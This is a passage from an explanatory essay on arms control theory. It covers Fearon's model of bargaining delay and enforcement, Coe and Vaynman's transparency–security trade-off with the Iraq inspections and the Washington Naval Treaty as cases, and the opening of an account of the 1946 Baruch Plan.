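The condition comes from comparing each state's payoffs from complying and from cheating. If state 1 complies, it gets z per year forever, which is worth z ÷ r today. If it cheats, it gets a per year until the other side responds, then loses c₁ per year. The first logarithm is the value of rΔ at which state 1 is indifferent between complying and cheating, and the second is the equivalent value for state 2. Both states must comply for the deal to hold, so the smaller logarithm is the upper limit on rΔ.

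Suppose that a = 5, c₁ = c₂ = 0.2 and the states have agreed on x. State 2 gets only 0.3 a year, so it is the more tempted to cheat. The logarithm for state 2 is ln(5.2 ÷ 4.7), or about 0.10. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the deal holds if the lag between cheating and a response is no more than about two years. An equal split would hold with a lag of up to 2.9 years, because neither side's share would be so small. The unequal deal would also be more secure if state 2 had more to lose without an agreement. If c₂ were 1, state 2 would keep to the deal even with a lag of 4.9 years. Fearon treats having little to lose without an agreement as a form of power, so in his model weaker states accept worse terms.

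So far the model agrees with the optimists of the 1980s. Patience, quick detection and painful alternatives all make a deal easier to enforce.

### How long the states hold out

If both deals are enforceable, the states have a reason to fight over which one to adopt. The gain from winning is the difference in value between the two deals, discounted and added up over the future, or (x − y) ÷ r. If x − y is 0.4 and the discount rate r is 5 per cent, the gain is 0.4 ÷ 0.05 = 8.

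Each year of holding out costs state 1 the 0.3 it could have had by conceding, plus the 0.2 it loses from having no agreement. It will be indifferent between conceding and waiting if the chance that state 2 gives in that year, multiplied by the prize of 8, equals 0.5. That chance is 6.25 per cent. The same reasoning applies to state 2, so the chance that one or the other gives in is about 12.5 per cent a year, and the average wait is eight years. Fearon's general formula for the expected delay, provided neither side gives in at the very start, is

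(x − y) ÷ (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

With the numbers above, the bracket equals 1, so the delay is 0.4 ÷ r. The table shows this delay alongside the longest detection lag at which either deal would hold, with a still equal to 5.

| Discount rate | Longest tolerable detection lag | Expected delay before agreement |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1.0 years | 4 years |
| 5% | 2.0 years | 8 years |
| 2% | 5.1 years | 20 years |
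| 1% | 10.1 years | 40 years |

When states value the future more, a deal becomes easier to enforce but takes longer to reach. A patient state cares more about the decades it will spend under the treaty, so better terms are worth more to it and a year's delay matters less.

The delay can be very wasteful. At 5 per cent, an agreement signed at once would be worth 20 to the two states together. In the contest, each state can expect only what it would get by conceding immediately, which is 0.3 ÷ 0.05 = 6, or 12 for the two together. Waiting therefore loses them 8 on average, which is the full value of the prize they are fighting over. This is the worst case. The same game has other solutions in which one side is likely to concede straight away, and the model does not determine which solution real governments would follow.

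The wait is shorter when each state loses more from disagreement. If each state lost 1 a year without a deal instead of 0.2, the average delay at 5 per cent would fall from eight years to about three. Moving the two deals closer together also shortens the wait. With x = 0.55 and y = 0.45, the delay would be about a year and a half.

States also settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will last only a limited time. Fearon contrasts arms treaties, which governments expect to last, with an agreement among central banks to support a currency, which has served its purpose once the currency is stable. In the example, if the states did not discount the future, they would settle after just under three years on average if the gains lasted ten years, and after more than eleven if the gains lasted forty. Negotiators who want a quick result might therefore prefer a treaty that expires, although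 an expiry date also lets each side reopen the terms later.

### Power and private information

In the version just described, the state that suffers more from the stalemate can be the one that concedes less often, which few people would believe of real negotiations. Suppose that c₂ rises to 0.6 while c₁ stays at 0.2. State 2 now suffers more, but state 1 concedes in about 64 per cent of contests, because each state's rate of conceding has to keep the other indifferent.

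Fearon's second version is more plausible. Each state knows its own cost of disagreement but not its rival's, and the states with lower costs hold out longer. He works with an extreme case in which the winner takes the whole yearly benefit and costs lie anywhere between 1 and 2. A state with cost c then waits

(1 ÷ r) × ln[c ÷ (2(c − 1))]

years before giving in. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a state that loses 1.75 a year gives in after about 3 years, and one that loses 1.25 waits about 18. At 2 per cent, they would wait about 8 and 46 years. Delay now has a purpose, because only a state that can bear the stalemate will sit through it, and its rival learns from the wait that it needs better terms. The main result survives too, since the expected delay still grows as the discount rate falls.

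Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, also expects a longer shadow of the future to make bargaining less efficient, and designed an experiment to test this. In Tingley's model, a longer future worsens the commitment problem that comes with shifting power, whereas in Fearon's model bargaining stalls even though no state's power shifts.

Fearon's evidence on patience is indirect, because nobody can observe a government's discount rate. He uses the expected life of an agreement as a rough substitute. Russia and Japan have disputed the Kuril Islands for decades, losing trade and investment as a result, and any settlement would presumably be permanent. Governments agree on short-lived currency operations much faster. The pattern fits the theory, but territory also provokes nationalism in a way that currency operations don't, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

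### Negotiations that never begin

If neither deal is enforceable, the states have no reason to bargain hard over terms, because nobody expects the terms to matter. A government might refuse to talk, or discuss only how monitoring could work. It might also sign something vague for political reasons, and the Shenzhen declaration may be an example.

Serious negotiations take place mostly where states already expect to be able to enforce the result, so anyone who studies negotiations will see few that fail for fear of cheating. Fearon calls this a selection effect. Suppose that of 100 possible agreements, 60 are unenforceable and never negotiated, 25 become treaties, and 15 stall over terms. A historian who studied only the negotiations would blame bargaining for every failure. If the historian also counted the agreements that nobody tried to negotiate, enforcement would account for 60 of the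 75 failures.

The historical literature has this bias. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, whom Fearon quotes, found little sign that fear of reneging had hampered the Bonn economic summit of 1978. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, negotiators made their key concessions only when the American government's authority to negotiate was about to run out. In the Uruguay Round of the 1980s and 1990s, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. These cases show that bargaining problems are common in serious talks, but not that enforcement matters less than bargaining overall.

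A good record of compliance has the same weakness. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states keep most of their treaties because they agree only to what they can enforce and avoid more ambitious cooperation. Fearon accepts the logic but suggests a way to test it. If governments were losing a great deal because they feared cheating, we should expect their leaders to say so and to look for better ways to monitor each other. He thinks this was only partly true of the early Cold War, and that the dispute over terms was then the larger obstacle to arms control.

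Fearon also distinguishes bargaining from the concern with relative gains that Grieco described. A government may fight for the larger share of a deal simply because it wants more. In Grieco's study of trade talks between the United States and the European Community, Fearon finds little evidence that either side feared how the other might later use a larger share.

### Why states don't split the difference

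The most obvious objection to the model is that it allows only two deals. A state that wants 0.7 and a state that offers 0.3 could settle on 0.5 and save eight years. Fearon concedes that this is probably his most restrictive assumption. In standard models where both sides know everything and can offer any division, they usually agree at once.

Efficient bargaining depends on conditions that rival states seldom meet. Lake and Wan (2025) trace the idea to the economist Ronald Coase, whose conditions were a legal framework for liability, perfect information and no transaction costs. When states have private information, theory gives no clear prediction about whether they will delay agreement. In some models, they settle quickly when they can make any offer. In others, a tough state still proves its toughness by waiting, and has to wait longer when waiting does it little harm.

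The middle may also be unavailable for a tactical reason. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, considered two parties who both know the full range of deals that each would accept. At any point in that range, at least one party would have conceded more and the other knows it, so there is "no resting place". One way for a party to win is to make itself unable to concede further.

Schelling's example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Paying $17,000 for the house would then cost the buyer $22,000, more than it is worth to them. A seller who knows this must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But if the seller has meanwhile made a similar bet not to accept less than $19,000, there is no sale, even though both would have preferred a sale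 at either price to none.

Governments do something similar when they rouse public opinion against concessions or send negotiators whose instructions only a legislature can change. The tactic works only if the other side can see it, which is why Schelling suggests that parties who fear a stalemate may agree to negotiate in secret. A leader who has promised voters never to accept less than x has ruled out the compromise at 0.5, and the bargaining starts to resemble Fearon's contest between two deals. Fearon also gives a more ordinary reason, which is that a government may need months to get its ministries and interest groups behind one proposal and cannot easily produce another.

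States are less unified than the formulas assume. *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith, 2022) models leaders who may lose office and agreements that their successors may renegotiate. Elections affect which deals a leader will sign and who will control policy afterwards. A foreign government can also influence the election by what it offers before the vote. It might hold out because it expects to face an easier negotiating partner next year, or improve its offer to help the current leader survive, and a single discount rate cannot represent both choices.

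Power affects which compromise the states reach, if they reach one. In a 1991 study of global communications, Krasner argued that governments were disagreeing about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of deals that cannot be improved for one side without making the other worse off. In the running example, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 all lie on the frontier, since each divides the whole benefit of 1, and more information would not help the states choose among them. Governments agreed on rules for some communications issues but not for others, and Krasner explained these outcomes by the states' interests and relative power. He presented this as a rival to the view that cooperation fails because states cannot monitor and enforce it. Fearon objects that states ordinarily face both problems, first agreeing on terms and then monitoring and enforcing them.

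When more than two states are bargaining, a state that holds out runs a greater risk, because the others may go ahead without it. France and Germany threatened to do this while Britain resisted parts of what became the Single European Act. In Fearon's model, such a threat works much like a higher discount rate. A state that discounts at 2 per cent but faces a 3 per cent yearly risk of exclusion would concede about as readily as one that discounts at 5 per cent and faces no such risk. The threat does not work against a state whose participation is essential. For example, a treaty on the world's largest nuclear arsenals would mean little without the United States or Russia.

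### Side payments and their limits

A side payment is a transfer that compensates one party for accepting terms it dislikes. If state 1 gets x and pays 0.2 a year to state 2, both end up with 0.5. If the payment stops when either side cheats, it also makes the deal easier to enforce, because state 2 has as much to lose as an equal partner. The states then have to agree on the size of the payment, but they can adjust money more finely than most military limits.

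Payments fail if a state can profit by pretending to need one. In *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, Urpelainen (2012) considers deals that change states' outside options, meaning what each could do if cooperation later broke down. For example, if North and South Korea both cut their forces, the North's vulnerability would depend on how much help it could expect from China in an emergency, and the South's on how much it could expect from the United States. Neither can be sure what the other's ally has promised.

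Urpelainen calls a state vulnerable if deep cooperation would badly weaken its outside option, which is what it gets if cooperation collapses. In a numerical version of the model, deep cooperation produces 2 for the pair and shallow cooperation produces 1. If cooperation collapses after a deep deal, a vulnerable state gets −4 and a secure one gets −1. The states renegotiate the benefits after they have made their cuts, and each gets its outside option plus half of the pair's gain from continuing to cooperate. When a secure state faces a vulnerable one, that gain is 2 − (−4 − 1) = 7, so the secure state gets −1 + 3.5 = 2.5 and the vulnerable one gets −4 + 3.5 = −0.5.

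The vulnerable state would refuse such a deal. But if everybody knew who was vulnerable, a payment of 1 would leave it with 0.5 and the secure state with 1.5, and neither would do better with shallow cooperation, which gives each 0.5. If vulnerability is private, a secure state has to decide what to say about itself:

| The secure state's partner | Payoff if it tells the truth | Payoff if it claims to be vulnerable |
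|---|---:|---:|
| Also secure | 1 | 2 |
| Vulnerable | 1.5 | 2.5 |

A secure state that claims to be vulnerable either collects a payment it does not need or avoids making one. Every state therefore claims to be vulnerable, and the others learn nothing from the claim. Urpelainen finds that a forum where states merely describe their situations cannot produce deep cooperation between secure and vulnerable states, even if the joint gain is large. The payment scheme assumes that states can trust each other to pay, and cooperation would be even harder if they could not.

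The same fear arose in French and German talks on a joint fighter aircraft in 1983–85. France would not accept West Germany as an equal partner without a substantial side payment, partly because German firms might learn enough from the project to sell fighters on their own. Nobody could say in advance how likely this was. Urpelainen mentions two remedies: signals that only a truly vulnerable state would find easy to send, and handing the policy itself to an international organisation so that no state can renegotiate. Such signals may not exist, since a secure state can usually bear the burden of sending them more easily. Handing over the policy is hard to imagine for nuclear forces.

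### Linking issues

States can also trade concessions across issues. Suppose winning on warheads is worth 4 to A and 2 to B, while winning on missile defence is worth 2 to A and 4 to B. Splitting each issue evenly gives each state 3, but letting A win on warheads and B on missile defence gives each state 4. International institutions can make such trades easier by bringing many issues into one negotiation. Fearon adds that they supply precedents for where to settle, set rules about who makes offers and when, and make it more politically damaging for a government to wreck the talks.

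Linkage can also widen the disagreement. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, writes that American officials would not want to make concessions that helped Russia win in Ukraine in exchange for arms control, and that Russian officials who favour arms control face colleagues who would rather save it as a bargaining chip. Once the two issues are linked, neither side can settle arms control, on which they might agree, without conceding something on Ukraine. In Fearon's terms, this widens the gap between x and y.

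Weisiger also thinks that leaders in Washington, Moscow and Beijing have not felt the danger of going without agreement. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed an earlier generation the danger of nuclear war, and nothing since has compared with it. Under Fearon's formula, delays are long when leaders see little harm in waiting, even if the true risk is high. A new crisis might change that perception, but it might equally persuade a government that nuclear threats are worth keeping.

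The government that asks for talks first may look as though it needs them most, and its rivals may demand more in return. Weisiger suggests that other states and international organisations can help by pressing for negotiations themselves, so that no rival has to ask first, but expects the effect to be limited.

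## Why can inspections make a deal harder to accept?

Once two states agree on terms, each needs a way to check that the other is keeping to them. Inspectors could do this, but governments have often refused to let them in, including some that had no banned weapons to hide.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains such refusals by a transparency–security trade-off: monitoring that proves compliance can also reveal information the monitoring side could use in a conflict. The paper begins with what states spend on their armed forces, which in 2016 was about $2.7 trillion worldwide, or 2.2 per cent of global output. Rivals that cut back together could keep the same balance of power for less money, yet they seldom do.

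### Why fear of cheating is not enough

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think the usual explanation for failed arms agreements, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete. A government can prove that a factory is not making missiles by letting its rival look inside, though it can't easily prove how hard it would fight. If inspectors could go anywhere without notice, they would detect cheating at once, and the rival could respond as quickly as it would have without a treaty, so neither side would have to trust the other. Fear of cheating therefore prevents a deal only if something stops states from allowing enough inspection.

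Debs and Monteiro found that peace prevails when a state's arming is perfectly visible. Coe and Vaynman later asked why a state that would gain from peace does not make its arming visible. Expense does not explain it, because inspectors cost very little compared with weapons.

Some deals need no inspectors because each state can check its rival's compliance without the rival's cooperation, using satellites, spies and intercepted communications. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement that relies only on this unilateral monitoring a closed deal. An open deal adds cooperative monitoring, in which the monitored state helps, for example by admitting inspectors or handing over data.

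### How much detection a deal needs

In the basic model, state B could arm, and state A watches for signs that it is. Under a deal, A gives B better terms in their dispute, and B does not arm. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends and the two states return to whatever would have happened without it, such as an arms race or a war.

B will keep its side of the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V].

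The symbols mean the following:

- δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period.
- λ is the chance that B's attempt to arm succeeds within one period.
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, or how much more the deal is worth to the two states together than what they would get if it collapsed.
- k is what one period's attempt costs B.
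- W is the value of B's future once it has the new weapons.
- V is the value of B's future if A catches and punishes it.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, and the left-hand side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating. A can offer B a reward of up to S for complying, because any more would leave A better off without the deal. B loses the reward if its attempt to cheat succeeds, since everyone then sees the new weapons, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. The probability that B loses the reward is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ).

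Suppose that δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.05 and S = 1. If successful cheating would gain B 2 (that is, W − V = 2), the condition becomes

0.18 + 0.72τ ≥ 0.31, or τ ≥ 0.18.

A must therefore have at least an 18 per cent chance of detecting an attempt in each period. If B would gain 4 from successful cheating, the right-hand side rises to 0.67 and A needs at least a 68 per cent chance of detection. The example holds S and V fixed, but in the full model a more valuable weapon would also change what each state could expect without a deal.

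Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It can be well short of certain detection because a cheating state risks being caught in every period. If B kept trying until it succeeded or was caught, A would catch it about 42 per cent of the time with an 18 per cent chance of detection per period, and about 73 per cent of the time with a 68 per cent chance.

| Gain from successful cheating | Chance of arming in one period | Surplus from the deal | Detection needed |
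|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 20% | 1 | 18% |
| 4 | 20% | 1 | 68% |
| 4 | 10% | 1 | 27% |
| 4 | 20% | 2 | 22% |

An agreement needs less monitoring when the weapons take a long time to build, because the watching state has more chances to notice. It needs more when a state already has the skills to build them quickly, or when fewer weapons are permitted. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden warheads would change the balance of power far more if nobody else had any. Abolition, a goal that every P5 member endorses, therefore needs some of the most intrusive inspections.

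If satellites and spies would detect cheating 20 per cent of the time, they could support a deal without inspections when the gain from cheating is 2, but B has to allow inspections when the gain is 4.

### How much a state can safely reveal

An inspector who visits an air base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles may also learn which hangars are empty, how good the radar is and where an attack would do the most damage. If state B admits inspectors from state A, A has a better chance of catching B cheating, but the visits can also improve A's prospects in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of openness, A would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. A might promise not to, but B has no reason to believe it. B avoids this commitment problem by keeping the inspectors out.

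Openness must therefore stay low enough that A still prefers the deal to attacking B. Coe and Vaynman call this the security requirement. In the model, the deal has to be worth at least as much to A as attacking an open B, and at least as much to B as expelling the inspectors and arming. If those two alternatives together are worth more than the deal, no division of its benefits will satisfy both states.

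Suppose that monitoring that detects more than 50 per cent of B's attempts to cheat would reveal so much that A would rather attack. If successful cheating is worth 2 to B, any detection level between 18 and 50 per cent will support a deal. If it is worth 4, no level will, because B would cheat at 50 per cent and A would attack at 68 per cent. Both states would be better off with an agreement and could be willing to sign one, but no inspection regime would make it safe for both.

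In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can each build arms and inspect the other. If the trade-off is too severe for either state, they reach no deal.

How much inspections harm a country's security depends partly on what else the inspectors would see. A ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, would require visits to reactors and enrichment plants, which are large and few. A ban on turning that material into weapons might require visits to many military bases, because the work is small in scale and a government can pass it off as ordinary explosives testing. Inspections also do less harm in a country where civilian firms own the relevant sites and newspapers already report much of what an inspector would learn.

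In the model, states could always find a deal if inspections revealed nothing useful in a conflict. This result assumes that each period is short, so that B has little chance of finishing its weapons before A can react. With the numbers above, a gain of more than about 5.3 would tempt B to arm even if A were certain to detect every attempt. Even inspections that gave away no secrets may therefore not be enough when a state could complete a weapon before its rival had time to respond.

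### Iraq, 1990–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. Resolution 687 made the lifting of sanctions depend on disarmament and placed the burden of proof on Iraq, according to the Arms Control Association. A special UN commission, UNSCOM, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out the inspections.

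Unilateral monitoring was inadequate. Iraq had concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and afterwards it hid most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Iraq still had the scientists to start again, and Saddam planned to do so once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman conclude that only very intrusive inspections could have reassured the United States.

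Such inspections would have endangered Saddam. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed to see his palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Inspectors who questioned its officers about weapons could also have learned how to get past his guards.

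Coe and Vaynman's best evidence that this mattered to Saddam comes from recordings that American-led forces captured after the 2003 invasion. In the recordings, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to palaces, the Special Security Office or similar sites. A government could also hide weapons at such sites, but Iraq turned out to have none, so Saddam's fear for his own safety is a much better explanation for the obstruction.

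According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), American analysts came to assume that Iraq deceived inspectors because it had weapons to hide. Suppose a government with hidden weapons would block a palace inspection 90 per cent of the time. If a disarmed government would do so only 10 per cent of the time, a blocked visit should multiply the odds of hidden weapons by nine. If a disarmed ruler who feared a coup would do so 80 per cent of the time, a blocked visit should raise the odds by only an eighth. American officials were largely unaware of how much Saddam feared the inspections themselves, so they treated the obstruction as stronger evidence of hidden weapons than it was.

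Coe and Vaynman probably go too far when they argue that if inspections had not endangered Saddam, he could have let inspectors go wherever they liked, and the 2003 war would not have happened. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes how Iraq's leaders expected sanctions to continue whether they revealed more about their past programmes or kept denying them. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, likewise finds that Saddam and his advisers conceded less over time as they came to believe that no amount of compliance would end sanctions. If Saddam and his advisers were right, even inspections that posed no danger would have brought Iraq little reward.

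Saddam also had trouble controlling his own officials. Iraq had secretly destroyed its weapons in the summer of 1991, and in August 1995 Saddam ordered full cooperation with the inspectors. Officials still behaved as if they had something to hide, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. The trade-off explains Iraq's guarding of particular sites better than its failure to give a convincing account of weapons it had already destroyed.

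### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

Between the two world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships but could not agree to limit their armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to monitoring. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one before long "from one source or another", and a French delegate thought it hard to lay a keel "without the world knowing it". Spies could miss a ship that was slightly too heavy, but the Admiralty thought small excesses mattered little.

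The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not provide for inspections. It limited capital ships, the largest class of warship, and allowed no new one above 35,000 tons (British foreign ministry, FCDO, 1924).

| State | Total tonnage allowed | Ratio | Equivalent in ships of 35,000 tons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 15 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 15 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 9 |
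| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 5 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 5 |

One extra ship of the maximum size would have put Japan 11 per cent over its limit, and Japan could hardly have hidden it. Japan accepted the lower ratio partly because the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

Armies and air forces were much harder to watch. A country with conscription could call up large numbers of trained men at short notice, and an aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Inspectors could have checked limits on both. Allied officials had supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and the British and French governments thought the supervision had worked. France insisted that any wider agreement include inspections.

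Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how weak it was. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some of its stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Under the Locarno Treaty of 1925, Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack. Ministers feared that if the French saw "the bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty put it, they would stop believing the promise. The United States worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

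These British statements come from internal memoranda and cabinet discussions, so they are better evidence of motive than speeches would be. They show that, besides the risk that an enemy might exploit what it learned, Britain feared an honest inspection would undermine deterrence by revealing that its promise to protect France was hollow.

The success of the Versailles inspections is weaker evidence, because the Allies had imposed them on a defeated Germany, which could not demand to inspect France or Britain in return. The inspections show that inspectors could have detected violations, but not that a great power would have tolerated inspectors at home.

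Another possible explanation is that governments wanted to limit the weapons most useful for attack and leave defensive ones alone. In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman report little support for this in the conference transcripts and internal British and American discussions they examined. Governments did argue about which weapons were offensive, but each described the ones it relied on as defensive, and they never agreed on definitions. The two accounts are partly compatible. Limits that kept the American and Japanese fleets from attacking each other could have made both governments want a deal, while battleships were visible enough to make one enforceable.

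The Washington Naval Treaty held down competition in large warships for more than a decade. Japan gave notice of withdrawal on 29 December 1934, and the withdrawal took effect on 31 December 1936, according to UK Parliament's treaty record. Coe and Vaynman blame political changes in Germany and Japan for the collapse of the naval limits. Through monitoring, the other powers could see whether Japan was complying, but they could not make a later Japanese government willing to comply.

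### What the 40 per cent figure means

Coe and Vaynman also study Cold War negotiations, in which the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each could count without inspectors. They calculate that the arms races in their three sets of cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's inflation-adjusted military spending over the past two centuries.

The 40 per cent figure counts everything states spent on arms during the races, including money they would have spent under any realistic agreement, so it does not show that the trade-off caused 40 per cent of all arming. If the trade-off had blocked deals that would have saved a quarter of that spending, it would account for about 10 per cent of all arming. Nobody knows the true fraction. Coe and Vaynman claim only that the trade-off is common enough to explain "a substantial portion" of failures to control arms. They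 chose their cases to cover different periods, weapons and kinds of state, rather than at random, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how common the trade-off is.

### Is the real obstacle at home?

Earlier scholars, including Nancy Gallagher and Allan Krass, knew that fear of spying could hold up talks but thought domestic politics was the more serious obstacle. A president may want a treaty but be unable to get it through the legislature, or the armed forces and the diplomats may be unable to agree on what to propose.

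Coe and Vaynman reply that much of this domestic conflict is about monitoring. Hawks tend to think that a rival is more likely to cheat, or would gain more by cheating, than doves do. In the example above, a dove who thinks cheating would gain the rival 2 would accept an 18 per cent chance of detection, while a hawk who thinks it would gain 4 wants 68 per cent. If inspections posed no risk to the inspected state, the government could ask for 68 per cent and satisfy both. But if anything above 50 per cent is unsafe for that state, no treaty it can safely accept will satisfy the hawk, so hawks and doves fight over whether to sign one that satisfies only the dove.

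The reply works against opponents who sincerely worry about cheating, but not against a politician who dislikes the treaty for other reasons and uses verification as a respectable objection. If inspections improved, that politician would look for another objection. Coe and Vaynman themselves note that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted at home, confident that Moscow would refuse. A legislature can also make the trade-off worse. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) warn that domestic pressure for more transparency than a treaty needs may destroy the treaty.

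Domestic politics and security are hard to separate in the Iraqi case because Saddam wanted to protect his own rule. In the model, a ruler's fear of a coup has the same effect as a state's fear of invasion, since either can make inspections too dangerous to accept. The theory therefore applies widely, but "security" can then include a government's fear of its own people.

### Softening the trade-off

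Negotiators can try to design inspections that reveal fewer secrets without lowering the chance of catching a cheat. Under managed access, inspectors may enter a sensitive site, but the host can protect secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, allows a government facing a challenge inspection to cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a limited number of buildings at random. The government must then make a reasonable effort to show by other means that the parts it kept closed are not being used to cheat.

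Choosing inspection sites at random can keep much of a base secret while only modestly reducing the chance of detecting a violation. Suppose that a base has 20 buildings and inspectors may enter 10, picked at random. They will find a violation confined to one building half the time. If the violation occupies three buildings, they will enter at least one of those about 89 per cent of the time, even though half the base remains closed to them. These figures assume that the host cannot move anything after the inspectors choose.

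Inspectors might need to confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead, but a detailed reading of its radiation could reveal the warhead's design. A device with an information barrier takes the reading, compares it with an agreed standard and displays only a yes or a no. The host must be sure that the device does not leak or store the rest of the data, and the inspectors must be sure that nobody has rigged it to display a false yes. Both sides can trust the device more easily if they can examine it freely beforehand, but whoever handles it last has a chance to tamper with it.

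An X-ray sensor at the exit of a Soviet missile factory worked on a similar principle. It could identify a banned missile inside its canister without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman note that Moscow later complained the images were several centimetres larger than agreed.

In the running example, suppose such methods let A detect 70 per cent of attempts before learning enough to make an attack worthwhile. The safe limit would then rise from 50 to 70 per cent, and a deal that needed 68 per cent would become possible.

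States can also exclude their most sensitive sites from inspection. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives for weapons. Inspections of those bases could have helped the United States choose targets. Iran might have rejected an agreement without this exclusion, which critics saw as a loophole, and imperfect monitoring can still be enough to deter cheating.

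States could instead give the job to a third party, such as the IAEA, that reports only whether a state is complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, because the rival learns nothing else. But each state has to believe that the inspectors will report cheating and keep everything else secret. The CIA's use of UNSCOM gave Iraq good reason to doubt that inspectors would keep its secrets, and gave other governments a reason to ask whether international inspectors might also be working for someone else.

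Better satellites can make some inspections unnecessary, and joint experiments can show both sides how much a measuring instrument reveals. But new technology may also worsen the trade-off between transparency and security. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a summary of a seminar by Vaynman, raises this possibility for very small satellites, autonomous vehicles and artificial intelligence. Satellites that could track every mobile missile launcher would be excellent for counting them, but an attacker could also use the tracking data to target the launchers.

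## Why did the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy fail?

The United States and the Soviet Union discussed the control of atomic energy at a conference in Moscow in December 1945. The United States had a few atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, and neither yet had satellites to watch the other. Both governments said they wanted countries to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission, with twelve member states, to work out how to achieve this.

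### From the Acheson–Lilienthal report to the vote

Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare for the talks. The committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They called it "a place to begin". They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. States could still do research and operate power plants. In stages, the United States would hand over its knowledge, its plants and finally its bombs.

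President Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) suggests that Baruch changed the report partly to avoid looking like a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. On 14 June he told the Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

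Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later by proposing a treaty to outlaw atomic weapons. States would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that week.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
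| **Existing bombs** | The United States gives them up in the last stage | The same, with a survey of Soviet resources as a first step | States destroy them within three months |
| **Dangerous facilities** | The authority owns and runs them, including mines | The authority runs them, but private firms mine and refine | No international ownership |
| **Inspection** | The authority inspects what it does not run | The same, but covering private mines and refineries too | Inspection bodies under the Security Council, added in November |
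| **Punishment** | No rule on the veto | Swift punishment, with no veto | National penalties and Security Council action, with a veto |

On 30 December the Commission approved the essentials of the American plan by ten votes to none, according to an American government summary in the archive of the advocacy group ICAAD. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. (Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place this vote in the Security Council.) The Commission could only report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Debate continued into 1948, but the Department of Energy's *International Control* calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947".

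### Who gives up what first

American officials worried about giving away knowledge before getting anything in return. Acheson's committee estimated that the facts needed just to discuss the plan could shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. The American government had already published a semi-technical account of its bomb project, the Smyth Report, in August 1945, and the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Acheson's committee also left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

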